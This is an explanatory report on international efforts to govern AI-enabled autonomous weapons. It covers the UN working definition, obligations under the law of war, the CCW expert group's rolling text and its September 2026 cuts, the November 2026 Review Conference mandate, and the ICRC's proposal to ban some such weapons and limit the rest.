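# Governing AI-enabled weapons: human control, reliability standards and the arms race

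## What autonomous weapons are and what law already applies

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator carrying out those tasks. UN documents call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS). Navies have relied for decades on one kind, radar-guided guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. Newer ones use machine learning to recognise vehicles or people in camera images.

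Governments have argued at the United Nations since 2013 about whether autonomous weapons need rules of their own. Many states and humanitarian organisations want a treaty that bans some of these weapons and limits the rest. The United States and Russia, among others, say existing law is enough. Others want armed forces to wait until the technology has proved reliable. The University of Queensland's *Autonomous weapon systems* records general agreement that the law of war applies. There is much less agreement on what that law requires of a commander who lets a machine choose the target, and the answer depends on what exactly the machine does.

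### One strike, step by step

Suppose an enemy rocket launcher stands at the edge of a village. To strike it, a person or a machine has to find it (notice an object), identify it (recognize the object as a rocket launcher), select it (choose it as the target) and engage it (use force against it).

With a remotely piloted drone, people do nearly all of this. A pilot watching the video feed notices the vehicle, analysts compare it with pictures of known launchers, a commander approves the strike, and the pilot fires. The missile may steer itself in flight, but a person has chosen its target.

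An AI decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people, who then decide whether to strike. Here the software searches thousands of images, flags the vehicle as a probable launcher and puts it high on a list. If an officer accepts the entry, a crew carries out the attack. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the definition of autonomous weapons under discussion at the UN would not cover such software, although some people think its use, reportedly by Israel in Gaza, raises similar concerns.

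If the launcher fires a rocket at a base with a supervised defensive gun, the gun's radar detects the rocket, its computer identifies it as a threat from its speed and course, and the gun fires, all within seconds. A crew member switched on the automatic mode beforehand and can stop the firing, but does not have to do anything more for it to start.

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds something to attack. Once launched, it can find, select and strike a target without an operator. For example, a commander might send one to an area to attack rocket launchers. The munition patrols, detects a shape, compares it with a target profile (the set of sensor-readable features it treats as marking a target) and dives if they match. It can therefore strike a launcher that nobody on the commander's side knew existed.

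| | Find | Identify | Select | Engage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Person, through sensors | Person | Person | Person fires |
| AI decision-support system | Software | Software proposes, person checks | Person, from the software's list | Person fires |
| Supervised defensive gun | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine, unless a person stops it |
| Autonomous loitering munition | Machine | Machine, using a profile that people built | Machine | Machine |

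Soldiers and diplomats often describe these differences in terms of a loop. A human is "in the loop" when nothing fires until that person acts, as with the piloted drone and the decision-support system. A human is "on the loop" when the weapon fires by itself but a supervisor can intervene, as with the gun. "Out of the loop" means that nobody intervenes after activation. These terms describe a person's role in the firing sequence, not how much that person knows. An officer who approves a software-generated target after a glance is in the loop, but may know less about the target than a gunner who is on the loop with a clear radar picture and an empty sky.

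The table also simplifies military practice. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that NATO spreads selection over many stages: political guidance on which kinds of target commanders may consider, then target discovery, intelligence checks, legal validation, ranking and a final confirmation before firing. Even with the loitering munition, people choose the category of target, build the target profile and set how closely an object must match it. Sari concludes that no weapon fully automates identification or selection. The useful question is which of these tasks people finish before activating the weapon and which they leave to the machine.

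### The UN's working definition

The nearest thing to an agreed definition comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which drafts possible rules on autonomous weapons under a 1980 UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). From 2024 to 2026 the group worked on an evolving draft, the "rolling text". The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon and the technology that works with it, which together can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks.

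The draft adds that a system still meets the definition even if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. Someone always tells a weapon what to look for, so if an instruction such as "rocket launchers, inside this square, before noon" counted as choosing the target, no weapon would be autonomous.

The GGE adopted the final wording of its definition by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the definition now covers weapons and components "operating together" that can perform all three functions "in a way that results in loss of life". Under a companion clause, a system still meets the definition if someone uses it only to injure people or destroy objects.

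Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read the group's understanding of the passage into the record, according to a machine-generated UN transcript. Under that understanding, whether the definition covers a system depends on what the system can do, regardless of its makers' purpose. The definition covers a system if people name only a category of target, such as enemy tanks, and the system works out which objects to hit. It does not cover a system if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation.

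It is less clear what counts as a "specific group". In the debate of 1 September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Norway took the term to include a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road. On Norway's reading, it would not include enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield, even if the operator had picked out each of them. The chair's explanation depends on whether people determined the grouping, and does not obviously exclude those three. According to the United Nations transcript of the previous day, Bangladesh had asked for "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine every member, but the chair's explanation still used the looser phrase.

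Sari sees a different weakness in the definition, the word "together". Under the older phrase "functionally integrated", a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery was excluded because the battery can fire without it. The newer wording, which covers components that merely operate together, could include any sensor in a network that might pass data to a weapon, and which sensor does so may change from hour to hour. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) was more concerned that the definition would be narrowed. Shortly before the final session, it called the draft definition workable and urged states not to reduce its scope.

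### Four hard cases

The landmine is the oldest test case for defining autonomous weapons, because it goes off when something trips its sensor, hours or years after it is laid, without any person choosing the victim or the moment. The GGE's July 2024 draft exempted mines by name. *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, replied that mines do fit the definition, though other treaties already deal with them. The December 2025 draft dropped the exemption but left room to exclude certain types of system later. Whether a mine fits the definition depends largely on the verb "identify". A pressure plate responds to weight and cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor, so it can hardly be said to identify anything. The verb fits a sea mine that compares a ship's sound and magnetic field with stored signatures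 far better. China has resisted wording that would cover such devices. It told the September session that passively activated weapons have existed since the First World War, and that their operators can never fix the exact moment of engagement in advance.

A ship's close-in defence gun in automatic mode seems to fall within the definition. A supervisor's power to stop the gun doesn't change this unless the supervisor uses it. The gun mostly shoots at missiles, which carry nobody, but it can also hit a piloted aircraft, and under the chair's reading its usual purpose is irrelevant. Oddly, that reading would also cover a gun whose crew keeps it in manual mode, because the gun is still capable of firing by itself.

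The Harpy, a loitering munition from Israel Aerospace Industries, is a clear example of an autonomous weapon. Its crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, detects radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar goes silent. The munition selects which radar to attack, within a category of targets that people chose in advance.

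A drone that loses its radio link is harder to classify. Suppose a pilot locks on to a truck, jamming cuts the link, and software on board keeps tracking the truck and completes the attack. The pilot chose the specific target, so the drone is outside the definition. But if the software loses the truck behind some trees and then attacks another vehicle that looks like it, the machine has selected the target. The same is true if the drone is set to hunt for any truck once the link drops. The same drone could therefore be inside or outside the definition depending on its settings, which is awkward for a definition based on capability. Ireland warned the GGE on 31 August that this could create a loophole, because the operator's assessment of a target becomes more outdated the longer a weapon travels. Forty minutes of flight without a link would be much more worrying than four seconds.

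### China's narrower definition

China has proposed a much smaller category. It listed five features in April 2018, in a paper that Lawfare judged very narrow, and China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) turned them into a test for "unacceptable" weapons, which it would consider banning by treaty:

- lethality, meaning a payload sufficient to kill;
- autonomy, in the sense that no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task;
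- impossibility of termination, so that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started;
- indiscriminate killing, whatever the conditions, scenarios and targets;
- evolution, meaning that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond what people expected.

A weapon must have all five characteristics to meet the definition, and none of the hard cases does. The simple landmine comes closest, since it kills, acts alone, cannot be switched off and does not distinguish between the people who step on it, but it does not learn. The ship's gun has a supervisor who can shut it down. The Harpy attacks a particular class of object and does not update its own signature library. The jammed drone's attack began with a pilot's choice. The University of Queensland's overview finds that no existing weapon meets the definition and that none is likely to in the foreseeable future.

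China would leave "acceptable" systems to national regulation, on condition that people can suspend them at any time. A munition that does not learn and that nobody can recall would fall outside both this category and the "unacceptable" one, which covers only systems that evolve. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* argues that the scheme lets Beijing voice humanitarian principles while keeping room to develop supervised autonomous weapons. The proposed ban would also add little to existing law, because a weapon that kills regardless of target is already unlawful.

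### Duties in every attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, places duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. Whatever the weapon does, the legal question is whether the people behind it met their obligations.

Distinction requires attackers to strike only lawful targets, such as an enemy air-defence radar. A weather radar at a civilian airport is not a lawful target, even though it also sends out pulses that a munition might detect. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker should expect is excessive compared with the military gain. An enemy air-defence radar on the roof of an occupied apartment block is still a lawful target, but the likely deaths of residents may rule out the strike. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as checking what the target is,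 choosing a smaller warhead or waiting until the residents have left.

These duties apply to attacks on specific targets, but an autonomous weapon selects its specific target only after its user has activated it. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether this kind of object is a lawful target, and confirming that the object about to be hit is of that kind. A person can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or a civilian van. With the Harpy, people decide in advance that hostile radars are lawful targets, and the munition does the rest. Rafael's SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with an automatic recognition mode, takes over more of the verification because it classifies objects by visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant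 ones.

According to Sari, the ICRC holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when the user activates it. The user must then be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area of operation and at any time while it runs, will be lawful. Users can realistically be this confident only if target types, area and duration are tightly limited, and the ICRC wants those limits. Sari objects that at activation there is no specific target to judge. The ICRC also accepts that attackers must keep gathering information during an attack where feasible, and when a weapon finds its own targets, only the weapon can do this. Sari argues that a rule requiring people to make every legal determination beforehand would, taken literally, outlaw all autonomous weapons, which the ICRC does not propose.

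Sari's argument is logically stronger, but the two views differ less in practice than the argument suggests. A user who deploys a weapon for ten minutes over a patch of sea with no civilian traffic can know enough beforehand to satisfy either view. In a town, the user would usually fail the ICRC's test. Sari's approach leaves three ways to comply there, each with a serious drawback. The weapon can hand control back to a person, which gives up the speed that made autonomy attractive. It can make the remaining judgements itself, though there is wide agreement that current systems cannot weigh civilian lives against military gain. Or its designers can program it to break off whenever an attack would raise a question it cannot handle, which would happen often in a town.

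### Legal review and the Martens clause

Some of the law applies before a weapon is used. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to check, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. For instance, a ministry that wants to buy a munition that homes in on radar signals would need to find out whether it can distinguish military radars from civilian ones, and might approve it only for use far from airports.

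Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a treaty, stressed to the GGE that such reviews are a legal obligation. The Protocol imposes that obligation on its parties. Türkiye, which is not a party, stated for the record before the GGE adopted its report that each state will conduct reviews according to its own obligations. The United States is not a party either, and reviews autonomous weapons under its own Directive 3000.09. The UN definition could also expand what all states have to review. Sari notes that if a sensor network counts as part of a weapon because it may feed a targeting cycle, states may have to review equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon.

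The Martens clause covers cases that no treaty addresses. It is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, and is restated in the rolling text, which says that where no agreement covers a case, civilians and combatants remain under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". No treaty mentions a drone that picks out fighters by the way they walk, for example, but a state that fielded one could not argue that this omission makes it lawful. Lawyers disagree about how much further the clause goes. Some treat public revulsion at machines killing people as a legal reason in its own right against such weapons. Others read the clause as a reminder that customary law still applies where treaties do not.

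### The CCW and its consensus rule

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) covers weapons that states deem to be "excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects". Its prohibitions are in separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and a state that joins the convention chooses which protocols to accept. A treaty on autonomous weapons could become another protocol, and China has named the protocol on blinding lasers as a model.

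The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state objects. A single government can therefore block a text or demand changes before letting it through. The article *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* argues that a few highly militarised states have used this rule to dilute reports and hold up new law. In September 2026, Austria welcomed the GGE's report but told the preparatory meeting that the text had lost important paragraphs and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

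The Review Conference that November showed the rule's effect. Nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a legally binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), but the conference agreed only to spend two years drafting an "international instrument". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the shortfall to American and Russian opposition. The rule also helps keep those governments in the talks, since nobody can outvote them. Russia, which sees no need for new prohibitions, calls the CCW the best possible platform for the subject and considers discussion elsewhere counterproductive.

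## What governments have agreed in treaty talks since 2013

By December 2026, thirteen years of talks had produced a set of guiding principles, a working definition, a non-binding list of rules and a plan to draft firmer rules, but no treaty.

The talks began under the CCW in November 2013. Earlier that year Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had asked states to halt work on robots that choose whom to kill until states agreed on a framework. The CCW's members instead asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on the technology, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Similar meetings followed each year until 2016, when the members set up the GGE.

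### The eleven guiding principles of 2019

The GGE's first substantial product was a list of principles. It agreed on ten in 2018 and added another, on human-machine interaction, in 2019. The CCW's members endorsed all eleven that November. In condensed form:

- IHL applies fully to all weapon systems, including autonomous ones.
- Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.
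- Human-machine interaction can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, but should ensure that its use is lawful.
- States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command.
- States must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful.
- States that develop or acquire such weapons should consider hacking, proliferation and theft by terrorists.
- Risk assessment belongs in design, testing and deployment.
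- States should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law.
- Policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human.
- Policy measures should not hamper peaceful uses.
- The CCW is an appropriate forum because it balances military necessity against humanitarian concerns.

Governments that disagreed about a treaty could all accept this list, partly because it defined the human role so loosely. A state could satisfy the principle on human-machine interaction by having an officer approve every shot, or argue that engineers had satisfied it when they set the weapon's parameters years earlier.

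### From stalemate to the 2023 mandate

Campaigners hoped the CCW's Review Conference of December 2021 would open treaty negotiations, but it only told the GGE to keep considering proposals. Kahn (2021) noted in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* that the talks had by then lasted eight years.

In its 2023 report, the GGE recognised that control over autonomous weapons was needed but did not explain what control required. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* called the report's main prohibition a "meaningless tautology" because it amounted to a ban on using weapons that could not be used lawfully. The campaign also complained that the group had dismissed widespread demands for explainability, reliability and traceability, and for weapons that people can adequately understand and predict; the same demands were made again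 three years later.

In November 2023 the CCW's members gave the GGE a more specific mandate, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument ...". An instrument can be anything from a binding protocol to a political declaration, so governments that wanted a treaty and those that opposed one could both agree to start writing. The group had to report to the next Review Conference, in 2026.

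### Votes in the General Assembly

Meanwhile, supporters of new rules turned to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by majority vote. These resolutions do not bind states, but each vote records which states are opposed.

In December 2023, the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 78/241, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on autonomous weapons. The vote was 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted no. A year later, the Assembly passed Resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no. That resolution led to the Assembly's first meeting on autonomous weapons, in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. Officials from 96 countries attended, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025).

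In December 2025 a third resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. This time the United States and Israel joined Russia in voting no. The United States had supported both earlier resolutions.

These majorities overstate support for a treaty. The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 while opposing a binding instrument in Geneva, and other governments could also favour discussion but not a ban. China, whose consent a CCW treaty would need, abstained in both years.

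### Summits on responsible military AI

A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), covers all military uses of AI, including the decision-support software that the GGE's definition leaves out. The Netherlands created the series, according to Just Security, an American forum on law and security. The summits' declarations are voluntary.

About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed the second summit's "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. SIPRI notes that the organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026. At that summit, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration. The signatories included Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, but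 not the United States or China.

*Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that both powers are abandoning initiatives meant to prevent the worst outcomes of AI warfare. Their refusal to sign even a voluntary declaration fits that view and suggests that they object to more than binding law.

### The rolling text

The GGE spent its three-year mandate on the rolling text. It met for ten days a year. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, held many informal consultations between sessions and revised the text after each round of comments. The version of 18 December 2025 has five parts, which delegates called boxes.

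| Box | Subject | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| I | Definition | What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system |
| II | Existing law | IHL applies in full, and its duties fall on states and people |
| III | Prohibitions and control | Bans on some weapons and uses; human judgement and control over the rest |
| IV | Steps throughout a weapon's life | Legal reviews, realistic testing, training, measures against biased data and automation bias |
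| V | Responsibility | Accountability of states and individuals, investigation of incidents |

Box III follows the two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. Its first paragraphs prohibit using weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot be used lawfully. They also prohibit using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. Most of this restates existing law. One paragraph went further by covering more than use. Under it, states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. They could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy those afterwards.

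For the remaining weapons, Box III calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a compromise for governments that rejected the older phrase "meaningful human control". It lists measures that states "should" take, such as limiting the area and duration of an attack. Most of the draft's firmest wording therefore applies to things that were already illegal, and the new safeguards are only recommendations.

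The definition in Box I had also changed. In November 2024 the group provisionally agreed on a version covering systems that could "identify and/or select, and engage a target" (Congressional Research Service, 2025). By December 2025 a system had to identify, select and engage a target. A weapon that selects among objects people have already identified could therefore meet the earlier definition but not the later one.

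As the text developed, more governments said they were ready to use it as the basis for negotiations. Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament programme that monitors the talks, reported that 42 states did so in September 2025. By August 2026 the total was over 70, including 66 parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

None of the wording was final, however. The December version begins with a note that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a government could accept a paragraph for two years and still strike it out on the last night.

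### What the group cut in September 2026

The chair updated the rolling text in June 2026 and turned it into a draft report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1), which the UN circulated on 7 July. The group had this draft in front of it when its final session opened on 31 August.

According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft dropped the December text's restriction of autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, which can change. For example, a civilian bus may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. The ICRC wanted the restriction back, along with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The July draft was stronger than the December text in another respect, because its paragraph 39(c)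 required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, four words that do not appear in the December version.

The chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he said he had removed the paragraph on manufacturing because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, and "should" would have made existing obligations look optional. He suggested that the matter could return in future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal but did not oppose the draft.

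Most delegations that spoke that morning wanted to stop there. South Korea said the group had reached its destination. Switzerland called the text a "minimum substantive basis" and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Russia welcomed a step towards consensus but wanted more "fine-tuning". The United States praised the general approach. Its remaining concerns were about how the draft stated the law, and it described resolving them as "a technical exercise".

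The group made much larger changes on the final day, when it met behind closed doors into the night and adopted its report by consensus. The table combines the ICRC's description of the July draft, the chair's statements, and press and campaigners' accounts of the deletions.

| Subject | Before the cuts | In the adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture of unlawful weapons | A paragraph told states to refrain | No such paragraph; the chair dropped it on 3 September |
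| Performance | Weapons had to be predictable and reliable | No such requirement |
| Tracing and explaining decisions | Weapons had to be traceable and explainable | No such requirement |
| Ethics | Users had to take ethical considerations into account | No such provision |
| AI-identified targets | A human had to review them before an attack | No such provision |
| Stages covered | Design and development as well as use | No reference to design and development |
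| Legal standard | International law in general, IHL in particular | IHL |
| Human role | Human judgement and control | Human judgement and control still required |

The change of legal standard has practical consequences. During the session, Human Rights Watch (2026) had welcomed the broader phrase because it included human rights law. That law governs police work and border control, where officers may use lethal force only as a last resort. A text tied to IHL alone offers little protection to someone facing an autonomous weapon outside an armed conflict.

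The provision on reviewing targets is harder to assess because it can be read in two ways. Read literally, it would require a person to check every target before an attack, which would exclude most autonomous weapons, since the group defined them by their ability to select targets without a person. On a milder reading, people would only have to check a list or category of targets in advance. The nearest passage in the December version was closer to the milder reading. It called for a human assessment of legal obligations, particularly "with regard to the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions".

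The adopted report replaced the requirements on performance with a weaker test. Presenting the report a week later, in den Bosch said that its safeguards rested on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. A commander may understand that a weapon misidentifies one vehicle in five, but that does not make the weapon reliable. Deleting the performance requirements does not make such a weapon lawful, since the duties of distinction and precaution still apply. But it removes an agreed standard that a government could have written into its testing rules or cited against another government's weapon.

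Türkiye joined the consensus on the report but said before its adoption that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. It added that references to control and human judgement created no standard beyond existing IHL.

### The American and Russian part in the cuts

The Washington Post published the most detailed account of the final day on 26 September 2026, citing three people familiar with the talks and documents it had reviewed. According to summaries in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) and NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), American and Russian diplomats spent roughly 15 hours revising the document. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", the clause on ethics and the provision for human review of targets identified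 by AI. The UN had switched off its cameras, and civil society observers had to leave. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten lawyers, nearly twice the staff of many others, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

The State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

Other evidence supports the main points. On 4 September, during the talks, the Reuters article *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the two countries had proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat told Reuters that the American position had hardened over the previous six months and that Washington now wanted something closer to guidelines. Two diplomats said that the United States had formally asked at least six countries to support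 its position on the draft. One of them took this as a sign that Washington was trying to reach consensus. Russia's mission did not comment, and the American mission did not immediately reply. Austria's public complaint about last-minute changes by "a few delegations" is also consistent with this account, although Austria named nobody.

The most likely reason for the deletions is that some delegations did not regard the terms in paragraph 39 as agreed terms of IHL or as having a shared meaning, as the chair had said on 3 September. The United States had told the same meeting that the text should state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not one. That is a serious argument against presenting "reliable" as existing law, but it does little to justify deleting the word from a non-binding document, where the group could have kept it as a recommendation.

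The cuts are also somewhat inconsistent with American policy. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for China's Xinhua news agency, relayed the Post's observation that the Pentagon's own 2023 directive contains several provisions similar to the deleted ones. President Trump ordered an update of that directive in June 2026, but the government had not published it by late September. American diplomats may not have wanted to commit internationally to language that the Pentagon was about to revise.

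The text still treats human control and judgement as necessary for compliance with the law, so Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch overstated the result when she said it "could mean machines can make life-and-death decisions without human control". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) was more measured about the report as a whole, finding that it did not fully reflect the progress made over three years but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

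### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol, warning that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". Russia wanted the GGE to "remain a forum for discussions", according to the United Nations transcript. In October, Oleg Postnikov, a senior official in Russia's foreign ministry, rejected an immediate ban, according to *Russia, US reject a ban on autonomous AI weapons* (Kitson, 2026).

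The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended on Saturday the 21st, a day later than planned. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a legally binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the week. JURIST describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument.

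*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites another total from that week, the campaign's figure of 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. The campaign's director, Nicole van Rooijen, put the number of opponents at about a dozen, including the United States, Israel and Russia. All these counts come from an organisation that wants a treaty, and they depend on how it classifies diplomatic statements. Even by the lowest count, supporters greatly outnumbered opponents, but a majority was not enough under the consensus rule.

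The United States argued for voluntary norms instead of a treaty. Russia raised procedural objections and repeated its view that existing law is enough. It also cited a paper it had submitted in 2024, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

The conference agreed on a two-year mandate for the GGE to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems in 2027 and 2028, JURIST reports. The 2023 mandate had asked only for "elements of an instrument", so the group has moved from listing possible contents to writing the document. The group will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and states will decide only after the drafting is finished. Governments are no closer to agreement on the legal form than they were in 2023.

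Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion and noted that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. The Red Cross judged the outcome a failure and regretted that the conference had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules (ICRC, 2026). Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted and said it would delay prohibitions on autonomous weapons aimed at people.

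Thöni could hardly have obtained more from a conference in which the United States and Russia each had an effective veto, and an obligation to draft an instrument is more than the discussion forum Russia had asked for. But the mandate's main weakness, as the ICRC identified, is that a government that wants only guidelines can take part in the drafting for two years, bargain over every paragraph, and then refuse to make the result binding.

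## The case for a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and limits the rest

Most advocates of a treaty want to ban only some autonomous weapons. The ICRC, the Stop Killer Robots coalition, Human Rights Watch and many governments favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit the weapons they consider unacceptable and put binding limits on the others. Under these proposals, navies could keep the guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

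The ICRC has worked out this approach in the most detail, and Stop Killer Robots welcomed its structure in *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres also asked the November 2026 Review Conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Groups of Caribbean, Latin American and West African states have each issued declarations calling for a binding treaty.

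### The two tiers

The ICRC (2021) had urged states to limit autonomous weapons since 2015, but had left open whether the limits should be law, policy or shared practice. In May 2021 it decided that they should be law. It recommended banning two kinds of weapon:

- unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which apply force directly against people.

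All other autonomous weapons would have to stay within limits. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the fullest list.

| Limit on | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Targets | Only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships |
| Duration and area | The weapon may operate only for a limited time in a limited area |
| Scale | A limit on the number of strikes |
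| Situation | Only where no civilians or civilian objects are present |
| Supervision | Where feasible, a person can supervise the weapon, intervene and switch it off; otherwise it must destroy or disable itself |

The ICRC does not give general figures for how many minutes an autonomous weapon may operate, how many square kilometres it may cover or how many strikes it may carry out. An hour of operation might be safe on the open ocean, but a minute might be too long beside a busy road.

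Under these rules, a commander could send a loitering munition to spend twenty minutes searching an empty stretch of desert for rocket launchers. The commander could not send it after a launcher at the edge of a village, because civilians live there, so a person would have to aim a weapon at that launcher instead.

The proposal has become stricter. In 2021 the ICRC mentioned restricting targets to military objects as just an example of a possible limit, but it now treats this restriction as essential. In its August 2026 working paper, it asked states to add the restriction and the ban on targeting people to the UN draft.

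Armed forces already observe many of these limits. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene. A treaty would therefore restrict little of what they do today. It would mainly affect what they do next, and the ICRC sees them moving towards using these weapons against more kinds of target, in more places and with less supervision.

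### Weapons whose effects nobody can predict

The argument for the first ban starts from existing law:

1. The law of war forbids weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires.
2. To direct a weapon that finds its own targets, users must be able to foresee what will trigger it.
3. With some autonomous weapons, users cannot foresee this.
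4. Using those weapons is therefore unlawful, even if they happen to hit only enemy tanks.

The ICRC compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". It is most worried about weapons that go on learning after activation, because they may strike in circumstances their users did not foresee. It is also concerned about opaque machine-learning systems, and about swarms whose drones react to one another and produce behaviour that nobody programmed.

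The best objection is that all weapons are uncertain, and if a known margin of error is good enough for artillery, it should be good enough for software. A gunner cannot say exactly where a shell will land but knows that most shells fall within a certain distance of the aim point. Engineers could likewise test image-recognition software on thousands of pictures and measure how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank, even if they could not explain the mistakes.

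The ICRC demands only "a reasonable degree of certainty", not perfect foresight. Artillery shells that miss their target land around a point that a person chose, but an autonomous munition that misidentifies a vehicle may strike anywhere in its search area. An error rate measured in a test holds only in similar conditions, and an enemy will try to change those conditions with decoys, false signals and hacking.

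This reply is convincing for weapons that learn during use or search a town, but weaker for a weapon with fixed software and a narrow task, such as recognising a type of warship far from shipping lanes. A commander could learn a lot from tests about how that weapon will behave, even if nobody can explain how its software works. The ICRC nevertheless lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those "likely" to be unpredictable. Read broadly, that could rule out much modern target recognition. Negotiators would have to decide whether the ban covers every weapon with trained software or only those whose behaviour testing cannot adequately establish.

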